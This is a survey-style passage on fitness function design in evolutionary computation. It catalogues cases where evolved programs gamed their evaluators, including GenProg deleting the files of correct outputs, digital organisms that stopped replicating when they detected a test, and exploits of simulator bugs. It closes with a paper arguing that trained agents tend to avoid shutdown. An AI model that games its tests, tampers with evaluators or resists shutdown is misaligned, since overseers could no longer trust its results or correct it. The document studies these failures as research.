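Perhaps the most informative result is that the robot evolved for speed and clearance reached the target area, coming within about 11 centimetres on every route, even though its score took no account of the target. One of the controller's inputs was the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the target, and the hand-written rules used this angle to steer. These rules already solved much of the task, so little of the robot's behaviour depended on the fitness function.

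Doitsidis, Tsourveloudis and Piperidis (2009) later reported the same experiment in a journal version, *Evolution of Fuzzy Controllers for Robotic Vehicles*. They still prefer the mixed score in their conclusion, but they also call the outcome score's similar performance promising for more complex tasks.

Neither set of figures is fully reliable. The journal version lists 3.771 for the hand-designed score on route 4, which lowers its mean to 3.684, but the measurements in the same article still give 3.981. Both papers print identical measurements for routes 2 and 3, although the efficiency figures differ. Those measurements reproduce the efficiency figures for route 2, so the measurements for route 3 are probably missing, and readers can't check the route 3 result.

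### Varying how much the designer knows

In *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, Hamann and Divband Soorati (2015) compared four classes of fitness function from the survey by Nelson and colleagues, which classifies fitness functions by how much the designer must already know about the solution. They evolved simulated robots with NEAT, the algorithm that Lehman and Stanley used, on tasks that included avoiding obstacles and periodically returning to a goal.

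The researchers judged the best controllers in several ways, including how quickly evolution converged, how well the controllers could adapt afterwards, and how they compared across the four classes. Using several measures is sensible because a single final test may happen to resemble one of the fitness functions and so favour the controllers evolved with it. The researchers found that building more knowledge into the fitness function can make it easier to evolve controllers for a task. They also warned that two studies of the same task may not be comparable if their fitness functions belong to different classes.

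A fitness function can also use a map as extra knowledge. *Investigating an A star Algorithm Based Fitness Function* (2018) compared a plain distance score with one built on A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route around obstacles. Robot bodies and controllers evolved together for navigation and obstacle avoidance.

In the maze with the dead end, a robot stuck 2 metres from the goal in a straight line may have 30 metres of corridor left to drive, and a score based on the remaining route would reflect that. In most cases the A* score produced fitter robots than distance alone, but its performance varied so much that the experimenters called the results inconclusive. They also identified problems with the score itself.

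### Comparisons since 2020

Hamann and Divband Soorati remarked in 2015 that few publications had studied the effect of different fitness functions, and recent comparisons still seem scarce. Some newer work makes related comparisons. In a 2026 capture-the-flag experiment, for example, Li and colleagues compared fixed evaluators with one that changed during the search, but they did not compare outcomes with hand-designed terms.

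In *Cartpole Problem with PDL and GP Using Multi-objective Fitness Functions*, Shannon, Nehaniv and Phon-Amnuaisuk (2021) evolved two populations of control programs for the cart-pole problem, in which a controller has to keep a hinged pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. They selected one population on two objectives that required little knowledge of the task and the other on three objectives that required a lot.

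The researchers deliberately chose a task in which an unexpected solution would bring no improvement, so the simpler score could give evolution less guidance but had no advantage to offset this. The experiment therefore measures how much worse the results are with a simple score in a bad case, which helps a designer decide how much effort to put into a detailed one. It can't measure the benefit of leaving evolution free to find unexpected solutions.

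*Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) varied how the terms were combined instead of the terms themselves. The score was their sum, their product or the lowest of them. Because no robot body is typical, the paper tested each version on a legged robot, a wheeled robot and a hybrid with wheel-like legs. The figures below are averages of each robot's worst distance, so smaller is better.

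| Combining rule | Legged | Wheeled | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.18 | 8.39 | 5.92 |
| Product | 6.53 | 3.59 | 1.23 |
| Lowest term | 5.83 | 3.58 | 1.30 |

The sum did worst for every body, and the product and the lowest term did not differ significantly. This is to be expected when the test measures a robot's worst result, because a sum lets good results make up for a bad one. Switching from the sum to the lowest term reduced the distance by 29 per cent for the legged robot and 78 per cent for the hybrid, so the size of the effect on one robot may be a poor guide to its size on another.

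### The results side by side

The table includes the maze and beacon experiments by Trianni and López-Ibáñez, which also kept the task fixed while changing the score. A dash means there is no comparable finding on transfer.

| Study | Task | Scores compared | Best result | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales and colleagues | Driving round a labyrinth | Sensor readings and manner of moving; manner alone; floor covered | Manner alone, after training on varied angles | The best robots did well in all three labyrinths |
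| Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis | Driving to a target | Distance; speed and clearance; distance and clearance | Near-tie between distance alone and the mixed score | Four routes in one arena, with no consistent winner |
| Hamann and Divband Soorati | Avoiding obstacles, returning to a goal | Four levels of designer knowledge | More knowledge can simplify the task | Adaptation tested, no winner singled out |
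| *Investigating an A star Algorithm Based Fitness Function* | Navigating past obstacles | Distance; planned route | Planned route in most cases, but inconclusive | — |
| *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* | Control of three robot bodies | Sum; product; lowest term | Product and lowest term | — |
| Trianni and López-Ibáñez | Exploring a maze | Speed and clearance as a product, a sum or separate objectives | Separate objectives | — |
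| Trianni and López-Ibáñez | Switching off beacons together | Outcome alone; outcome plus visits to beacons | Tie with two robots per beacon; outcome plus visits with three | — |

No kind of score did best in every experiment, and the results disagree partly because the experiments used different final tests. In the maze, an experimenter who tested the robots only on speed and clearance would have recommended the product score, even though its robots explored little.

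The tasks are also simple, and most involve driving around without hitting things. People already know how to do this well, so a designer can easily write useful hints into the score. The comparisons give little evidence about tasks where the designer's hints are likely to be wrong.

Making the same task harder can change the result, as it did in the beacon experiment. Even with two robots per beacon, Trianni and López-Ibáñez saw some outcome-only runs spend many generations with every controller scoring zero, until random changes produced one that switched off a beacon. Evolution then improved it quickly. With three robots per beacon, random changes seldom produced such a controller. A designer who had tried only the two-robot version would have seen no reason to reward visits.

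## Cases in which evolution exploited the score

The labyrinth robots that wove from side to side collected extra credit because of how a program counted floor cells. Researchers often run into loopholes like this, but they usually fix them and leave them out of the published paper. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, tried to record such stories before people forgot them. They asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the people involved as co-authors.

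The collection groups the anecdotes by the kind of surprise, but for someone writing a fitness function, it is more useful to group them by what caused the gap between score and intention. In some cases, the score measured the wrong quantity. In others, the tests were incomplete, the simulated world was faulty, or the agents could affect their evaluator. Krakovna and colleagues make similar distinctions for agents that learn from reward, separating badly specified goals from simulator bugs and from tampering with the specification itself.

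### Scores that measured the wrong quantity

Karl Sims wanted his simulated creatures to move over land by any means they could. He evolved their bodies, made of rigid blocks, together with the networks that drove their joints, and scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during its ten simulated seconds of life. His first populations evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, rather than limbs or snake-like movements. Some of them somersaulted, which kept them moving for longer.

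In a simplified case, a thin, rigid tower of height *h* topples onto its side. Its centre of mass starts *h*/2 above its foot, so it moves *h*/2 across the ground, half of what the earlier example of four creatures assumed. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of *h*/20 metres per second. Any tower taller than 2 metres therefore outscores a creature that walks at 0.1 metres per second, and a 4-metre tower scores twice as much as the walker.

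Longer trials favour walkers because a walker keeps moving after a tower has fallen. In a 100-second trial, the tower would have to be over 20 metres tall to beat the same walker. If the score counted only the last five seconds of a ten-second trial, a tower that had finished falling in the first five would score zero, whatever its height. Sims similarly gave more weight to his swimming creatures' speed late in the trial, so that a single push at the start counted for less.

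For land creatures he changed the start of the trial instead. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass reached its lowest point, and only then began measuring speed. A tower had already fallen by then, so the fall did not count towards its score. The builders of the Lego robots in the survey by Nelson and colleagues took much the same precaution.

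Peter Krcah later bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible, and two successive definitions of a jump failed. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of mass reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but it occasionally produced tall towers that stood still. If mass is spread evenly, a 15-centimetre creature raises its centre of mass from 7.5 to 14.5 centimetres by jumping, which scores lower than a motionless 30-centimetre tower with its centre of mass at 15 centimetres.

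Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start. A motionless tower now scored almost nothing, because its lowest block stayed where it was. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as much as before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which swung the foot high into the air.

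Lehman and colleagues do not say how Krcah repaired this second formula. He could have measured the height of whichever block was lowest at each moment, because a somersaulting creature nearly always has some part close to the ground. Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part, which seems to be the same measure, but his creatures exploited a fault in the simulator instead.

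Sometimes the measured quantity is sensible but the designer leaves out a constraint that any expert would take for granted. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that met the formal specification and outperformed the best known designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer's group evolved maps of underground rock to match the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion for how well the waves line up. The maps scored very well, but an expert rejected them because they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

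Adding terms for how an agent moves doesn't necessarily stop evolution from exploiting the score. In *Emergent Morphology*, simulated walkers earned fitness for locomotion and for holding their heads high, and lost it for moving their heads about or hitting the ground with them. All the populations got better at moving, but often by using the head in ways the score penalised. Some walkers swung it wildly to shift their weight, and others used it as a foot. The score was a weighted sum, so extra speed could make up for the penalties. The experimenter tried several weights for the head terms and found that choosing them was not simple.

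### Tests that left something out

A score may measure the right thing but in too few situations. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, is an example. Its user supplies a program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails. GenProg makes random changes to the code, and the fitness of each changed version depends on how many tests it passes.

When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests did not check whether the output contained the same numbers as the input, so for the input 3, 1, 2, the output 1, 1, 1 would also have passed.

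Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, describes an even earlier example in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. A small web server called nullhttpd had a security hole in the code that handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The developers supplied five tests of ordinary functions, such as fetching the home page, and one that exposed the hole. GenProg removed the code for POST requests, which closed the hole but left the server unable to receive data that way. Once the developers added a sixth test of ordinary functions, GenProg found a good repair.

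In another project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, because a random change can easily create an endless loop. GenProg then produced programs that slept indefinitely. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these programs stayed within the limit while doing no work.

People usually write software tests with human programmers in mind. No programmer would fix a sorting routine by making it return nothing, so nobody writes a test to rule that out. Weimer gives the example of a test that fails only if the output contains a certain bad string, so a program with no output always passes. In large open-source projects he also found tests that had little to do with whether the program worked, including one that passed on any day before 31 December 2012. He concludes that a repair can be no better than the weaker of the repair method and the tests.

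GenProg was useful despite these failures. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe it as proof that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. Lehman and colleagues report that in every GenProg case they describe, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs.

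Incomplete tests also affect agents that learn. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune studied why neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. They evolved networks whose connections could change during the agent's lifetime and presented each agent with a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous. The agent received a reward or a punishment for eating an object. The set of edible objects changed at random every generation, so evolution could not build the answer into the genome and each agent had to learn it.

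Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could use its last reward to predict the next object. After eating food, it could refuse the next object and eat the one after that, without identifying either. This strategy gets every choice right in a series of 100 alternating objects, but would get only about half right in a random order. The experimenters solved the problem by randomising the order.

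The loophole came from the sequence of test cases, so reading the formula for correct choices would not have revealed it. Neither the formula nor the simulated objects contained an error.

### Faults in the simulated world

Simulators calculate movement in small time steps, and the calculation is only approximate. At first Sims used Euler's method, which treats forces and speeds as constant within each step. This works well for slow movement but can go badly wrong for fast vibration. In the textbook case of a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the total energy by

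1 + (ωΔt)²

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is the speed of the vibration in radians per second. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1 per cent over 100 steps, which nobody would notice. If the weight vibrates ten times as fast, the energy grows to 2.7 times its original value over the same period, though nothing has supplied it.

Sims scored his simulated creatures on swimming speed. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gained them energy from numerical errors in the simulation and sent them through the water at impossible speeds. The system he published in 1994 calculated motion with a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the time step.

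Faults of this kind also occur in off-the-shelf physics engines, not just in simulators that researchers write themselves. Other groups later reproduced Sims's work on ordinary computers, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* discusses the deficiencies and pitfalls of the engines available for it.

Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots built from small cells of simulated muscle and supporting tissue. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be for each robot, using longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The populations evolved towards bodies of only a few cells, which vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

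The long time steps let the robots' lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. A cell falling at 1 metre per second moves 1 millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second but 1 centimetre in a step of a hundredth, so with the longer step it may be a centimetre underground when the simulator next checks. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cell upwards, which gave the robot extra energy. Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the rule for the length of the step.

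In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the equipment that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure that brakes the drums. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop, so programs scored better when they put less mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

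The evolved programs braked so hard that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store. The number then rolled over to zero, as a mechanical odometer does when it runs out of digits. The simulator recorded no force on the aircraft and therefore no stress, which gave a perfect score. Braking this way would have put an enormous force on a real aircraft. Lehman and colleagues don't describe how Feldt fixed the problem, but they say the case led him to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

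Their collection includes several more faults of this type:

| Aim | Fault | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims: creatures that jump | An error in the collision code when two corners of the same body touched | Creatures that knocked their own corners together and flew into the air | Sims corrected the code |
| The video game NERO: robots that find their way round walls | A little-known bug in the game engine | Robots that wiggled their way up vertical walls | The developers closed the loophole |
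| William Punch and physicists: carbon structures with low energy | The energy model allowed atoms to overlap | All the atoms at a single point | The physicists patched the model, the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration |

Results from the Atari game Q\*bert are harder to classify. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the game and used its points as the score. In one solution, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for the enemy's death but didn't take away a life, so the agent could repeat this until the trial ended. In another, the way the agent finished the first level prevented the game from moving on to the next. The platforms blinked, and the agent's points increased as it moved about, apparently at random. The record rose from about 24,000 points to nearly a million.

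The points were real under the game's actual rules, and the game was not a model of anything else. Whether this was a failure depends on what the researchers wanted, as with the flipped Lego block. The game's original developers didn't know about the second bug, but they had worked on a different version. Lehman and colleagues report no repair.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are also relevant to systems that work in the real world, because the underlying problem is a designer's false assumption, and assumptions can be false there too. For example, the designer of a system to improve traffic flow may assume, without considering it, that the software directing the traffic has no security holes.

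### Agents that affected or detected the test

In another GenProg experiment, the experimenters stored the correct output in text files and gave programs higher scores the more closely their output matched it. After several generations, many programs suddenly earned perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files with the correct output when it ran. It also printed nothing, so the test code found no difference between its output and the missing correct output.

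The deletion also gave every other program in the population a perfect score, so the program that deleted the files had no advantage. From then on, the population could change only by chance.

Another false success came from a mismatch in testing code. GenProg relayed the results of tests for the programming language PHP, but the two systems encoded a program's exit status differently. GenProg produced a version that always crashed, and the testing code misread the crash as a pass, even though the program had not altered that code.

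Weimer also lists candidate programs with damaging side effects. Some shut down the command shell that had started them. Others used so much memory that the operating system began killing programs, including GenProg itself. Some sent so many emails to the developers, who were renting computers from Amazon, that Amazon warned them they looked like spammers. Weimer does not report that any of this improved a program's score. Random changes to code can produce such effects without selection, but the effects show how easily a program under test can affect the system that tests it.

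In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on a board with no edges. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares at almost any distance. It evolved to open with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The network was supposed to play well, but because its opponents were part of the evaluator, it could also earn credit for a win by crashing them.

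Charles Ofria's digital organisms behaved differently in their test than outside it, without altering the test itself. Like the organisms in Tierra, they were short programs that copied themselves, and those that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated sooner. Ofria wanted to stop replication from speeding up so that he could study resistance to harmful mutations separately. He tested each mutant in an isolated environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent.

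Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, which made them a reliable signal. Organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs because mutants that did so survived, even without any understanding of the test.

When Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment, some organisms performed the tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally dropped the separate test and tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment, removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

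### What measuring outcomes leaves open

Most of these scores measured outcomes. Sims measured speed, Krcah measured height, GenProg counted tests passed, and the five-in-a-row network was rewarded for winning. Ofria wrote no fitness score and used only a test that removed some of the organisms.

Measuring outcomes removes a designer's errors about method, but the designer can still make mistakes in choosing the outcome, building the world in which the agent achieves it, or setting up the equipment or code that records it. Krcah chose the wrong outcome twice. Feldt chose a reasonable one, but his simulation calculated it wrongly. The experimenters who lost their text files had a reasonable measure and a working computer, but they let the programs they were testing delete the files used for comparison.

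Evolution can exploit the test conditions even on real hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high tone from a low one. The score measured exactly this ability, but only on one chip in one room. After 5,000 generations the circuit distinguished the tones perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. It even got worse when Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the working circuit, probably because of electromagnetic effects between components.

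Hand-designed terms would have prevented some of these failures. A reward for repeated steps would have given Sims's towers a lower score than a walker, but it would also have counted against the creatures he later evolved to move like inchworms or rock themselves forward. In Feldt's case, no term for good braking could have corrected the force calculation. A limit on brake pressure might have kept the calculation in range, but the designer didn't know about the overflow, so he would have needed another reason to add the limit.

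Few of the repairs rewarded a particular method. Sims changed the start of the trial, Ellefsen and colleagues changed the order of the objects, and Cheney and colleagues mainly changed the simulator. GenProg's users mostly added tests, though they also prohibited some behaviour. In these cases the researchers kept their intended outcome and corrected how they tested for it.

The freedom that lets evolution exploit a score also lets it find valid solutions that a designer would have ruled out. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. It reached them by turning its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round by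 inertia.

A formula that rewarded steady movement towards the target would have penalised the first half of that swing. An outcome score allowed the arm to work around the fault, but it also made the fault harder to notice, because the arm still reached its targets. The researchers found the fault only when they investigated the slow progress.

Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They expected to find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but evolution produced a robot that turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. They counted this as a success because they wanted as many ways of walking as possible, though the same gait would have been a failure for a robot with a camera on its back.

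### How far the anecdotes can be trusted

Other records support some of the stories. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions video outtakes of his creatures cheating in unexpected ways. Weimer described the GenProg cases in a lecture five years before the collection appeared. Lehman and colleagues also say they checked the accounts. There is little reason to doubt that experienced researchers, working independently, ran into these failures.

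The collection can't be used to estimate how often evolution exploits the score, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising results and then chose the best ones. Nobody knows how many projects the 90 submissions were drawn from. The share that produced a story would be about one in eleven if there were 1,000 projects, but less than one in a thousand if there were 100,000. Of the collection's 27 headed entries, some of which contain several stories, 16 describe valid solutions, impressive designs or parallels with biology rather than failures.

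Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between what researchers intended to select and what they selected is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field. This is an informed opinion, but they did not measure how often such mismatches occur. The list that Krakovna and colleagues maintain had about 60 examples in 2020. It drew on earlier lists and contributions from other researchers, so it doesn't measure their frequency either.

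The selection of stories also favours failures that are easy to notice. Krcah's somersaulting creatures scored nearly ten times as much as earlier ones, and Feldt's programs solved a hard problem almost at once. A loophole that improved the score by 5 per cent and made a robot's gait slightly odd might not prompt anyone to investigate, and would make a poor anecdote. The stories may therefore exaggerate how absurd a typical exploit is and miss many milder ones.

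For the same reason, the many stories about outcome scores aren't evidence that these scores are easier to exploit than hand-designed ones. A tower that wins a walking contest is more memorable than a robot that drives too straight because its formula rewards straightness. A fair comparison would need to count the projects that used each kind of score and match their search effort. Effort matters because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. Similarly, a formula that causes no trouble in a run of 100 generations could fail in a run of 10,000.

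Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them. This would give a better idea of how common such surprises are, but it would rely on memory and miss exploits that nobody noticed.

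## Agents that evolve and also learn from reward

Most of the agents described so far either kept the behaviour they were born with or adapted using inherited rules that needed no reward. When agents also learn from reward, both evolution and learning shape their behaviour.

*Learning and evolution* points out that evolution and learning have very different information to work with. Evolution receives one number for each agent, while a learning agent receives sensor readings throughout its life. These readings are plentiful but indicate only very indirectly how well the agent is doing. Evolution can make up for this by producing agents that convert some of their readings into a reward.

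An inherited reward could reduce the need to choose between measuring outcomes and designing fitness terms by hand. The designer writes a fitness function that measures only the outcome, and evolution selects rewards that guide the agent towards that outcome from moment to moment.

### Searching for a reward

The search has an outer and an inner loop. The outer loop generates a reward function and gives it to a new agent. In the inner loop, the agent learns from that reward over its whole lifetime. The fitness function then scores what the agent did, and the outer loop keeps and varies the reward functions whose agents scored best.

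Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined what such a search is looking for:

r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward function r in some environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E[ ] is the average over all the environments the agent might face, and "arg max" picks the r with the highest average. Finding r* became known as the optimal reward problem. Because h covers the agent's whole lifetime, including the early period when it performs poorly, a reward function that helps the agent learn quickly has an advantage. The best reward function for one learning algorithm may be a poor one for another.

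Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners varied between environments. An agent gained one point of fitness for each time step it was not hungry, and eating satisfied it for only one step. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step.

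Each agent lived for 75,000 steps and learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Instead of evolving the reward, the experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions in turn. Each assigned a value between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. These were the values of the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
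| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The fitness function ignores thirst, but the best reward penalises it. A reward that copied fitness, with a positive value for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very poorly. Letting both values vary helped, but every reward function that beat the best of these also penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The most effective penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two values in the top row. Rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive kept agents at the water when they should have been eating. The value of 1.0 for a thirsty agent that has just eaten looks odd but probably matters little, because agents were seldom in that state.

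A reward based on fitness gives an agent no immediate sign that drinking was useful. The agent has to drink, find the food and eat it before any reward arrives, and then needs many repetitions to connect the reward with the drink. The thirst penalty helped because the agents had limited time to learn. With unlimited experience it should be unnecessary, since Q-learning of this kind eventually finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it is given.

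Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, generalize this to claim that well-designed internal rewards can make up for an agent's limitations. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the existing results "weak mitigation", meaning that rewards exist that help a limited agent do better. Finding one by trying 3,240 rewards for 75,000 steps each takes 243 million steps, even with one environment and one setting of the learning algorithm. That may be worthwhile if many agents will inherit the reward, but much less so for a single robot.

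In a second experiment, the food was inside two boxes. When an agent opened a box, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. In one version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no behaviour could earn fitness in the first half of life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward function learned to open the empty boxes, and once the boxes held food, they collected it at almost their full rate from the start. Agents with a fitness-based reward began learning to get food from the boxes only after the food arrived.

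The thirst penalty and the box reward resemble the hints that designers write into fitness functions by hand, but they never entered the fitness score. A designer who adds a thirst penalty of 0.4 to a fitness function will breed agents that stay near water. If the same penalty is instead part of an inherited reward, agents that stay near water eat too rarely, score badly on fitness and leave fewer descendants.

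### Goals that evolve in a simulated world

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Their world had no explicit fitness function, and evolution supplied the reward. The agents lived among plants, carnivores, walls and trees, and each had two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves, and its inherited connection strengths changed as the agent learned. The evaluation network rated the agent's current situation, and its inherited strengths stayed fixed for life.

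Each agent had an evaluation network that rated its current situation, and the agent learned from changes in that rating. If the rating rose from 0.4 to 0.6 after a step, learning made the agent more likely to take that step in similar circumstances. If the rating fell, the step became less likely. The evaluation network therefore acted as the agent's inborn goals, and nothing ensured that those goals were sensible. An agent that gave high ratings to being near carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably die young.

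Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together kept more populations alive to the end of the simulation than either did alone, but they published no code, learning rates or statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world on a 100 by 100 grid and filled in the missing details. In their version, a full store of energy lasts 333 moves, a plant refills it, and ten collisions with a wall are fatal. An agent with more than 60 of a possible 100 units of energy can reproduce, which uses 50 units.

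They ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps. They also tested agents that used a short list of soft if–then rules in place of each neural network. The figures are average survival times in steps:

| What the population could do | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolve and learn | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learn only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
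| Evolve only | 837 | 1,013 |

The original finding held for both kinds of agent. But neural populations that could only evolve did worse than agents that moved at random and agents with fixed random networks, which lasted 864 and 905 steps respectively. The trials may have been too short for selection alone to achieve much.

Learning without inheritance did surprisingly well, given that an evaluation network that has not evolved would favour survival only by chance. Some of the benefit may come simply from agents changing what they do instead of repeating a fatal mistake. If so, evolved goals account for at most the gap between the first two rows, which is 61 steps for the neural networks and 128 for the rule lists. Part of that gap may come from better inherited actions.

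Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They discuss shielding, in which one part of an agent hides another part's faults from selection. If every agent quickly learns to correct a bad inborn habit, agents with and without the habit survive equally well, so selection cannot remove it.

### Keeping reward in line with fitness

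An inherited reward can also go out of date. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on how the others behave. The best reward therefore keeps changing, and evolution never finishes adjusting to it.

A reward chosen by the designer can conflict with reproduction from the start. This matters in a world without an explicit fitness function, where a lineage needs offspring as well as energy to continue. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) studied agents in NEW TIES, a simulated grid world where agents must maintain their energy and can also mate. Agents that learned from a reward based on energy lost interest in mating. Adding a reward for mating solved the problem.

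Abrantes and colleagues remove the outer loop. Their method, Evolution via Evolutionary Reward, gives agents a fixed reward for the survival and reproduction of the genes they carry, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that raises this reward. The method extends the idea of a team, whose members cooperate fully with each other and not at all with outsiders, to a family, whose members cooperate to varying degrees. On average, human siblings share half of their genes by descent and first cousins share an eighth, so two siblings or eight cousins count as much as the agent itself.

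They expected this to be more efficient because a learning algorithm uses everything that happens during a life, while evolution uses only the final result. In two simple environments modelled on nature, their method produced agents that were better at surviving and reproducing their genes than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. The method works only in simulation, where the program can look up which agents are related. Abrantes and colleagues claim that their reward always points towards survival and reproduction, but not that it is the best reward in the sense of Singh and colleagues.

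*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes agents whose reward keeps changing. The agents, called Ents, live in a simulated physical world 20 metres square, where they eat plants and each other, collect objects, and trade. Their reward has several components, each weighted by a coefficient. An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, together with an expectation of how much reward each component will bring. When it becomes a parent, it passes on versions that it has updated from its own experience, whereas ordinary genetic inheritance does not pass on changes acquired during life.

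Bailey then added harmful and helpful options to the world. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that it had at first found rewarding, did more of what helped, and responded appropriately to new objects. No one told the Ents to survive or adjusted their rewards during the run. The method still relied on human judgement, but in choosing the initial components and the rule for updating them.

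The rewards that evolve also depend on how hard it is to survive in the environment. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherited rewards for eating and for moving, and selection acted only through birth and death. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving, presumably because agents survived regardless of which rewards they inherited. Rewards for movement were smaller when food was scarcer or occasionally moved. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food.

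Researchers have since used language models to propose rewards. In Eureka, a system from 2023, GPT-4 wrote reward functions as short programs, simulated robots learned from them, and a separate measure of task success determined which ones the model revised. This measure has the same role as fitness in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, but the proposals are no longer random because GPT-4 draws on what people have written about robots and rewards. The rewards therefore include hand-designed terms again, though task success determines which ones are kept.

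### What selection leaves undetermined

Selection acts on what agents do, so it doesn't favour one internal goal over another when both lead to the same behaviour. In a field where all the ripe fruit is red and nothing else is, an agent that values ripe fruit and one that values red objects collect the same things and have the same fitness. In a field where the ripe fruit is green and the stones are red, the first agent still collects fruit, but the second collects stones.

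The reward found in the box experiment could fail in a new environment. Suppose the boxes there never contain food and opening one lowers fitness. An agent rewarded for fitness itself would learn to leave them alone. An agent with the best reward from the original search would keep opening them, because a half-open box still gives it the highest reward it can get when hungry. That reward was the best for the environments used in the search, which doesn't guarantee that it will work well in others.

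An evolved agent's reward may differ from fitness, and what the agent learns to pursue may also differ from the reward. According to *Reward Function Design*, many learning systems evaluate a plan using a learned estimate of its value rather than the true reward. Training brings this estimate closer to the reward, but the two can differ in situations that training did not cover.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumes that the agent learns one of them. The paper proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutting down when it faces a new situation in which it can choose whether to do so.

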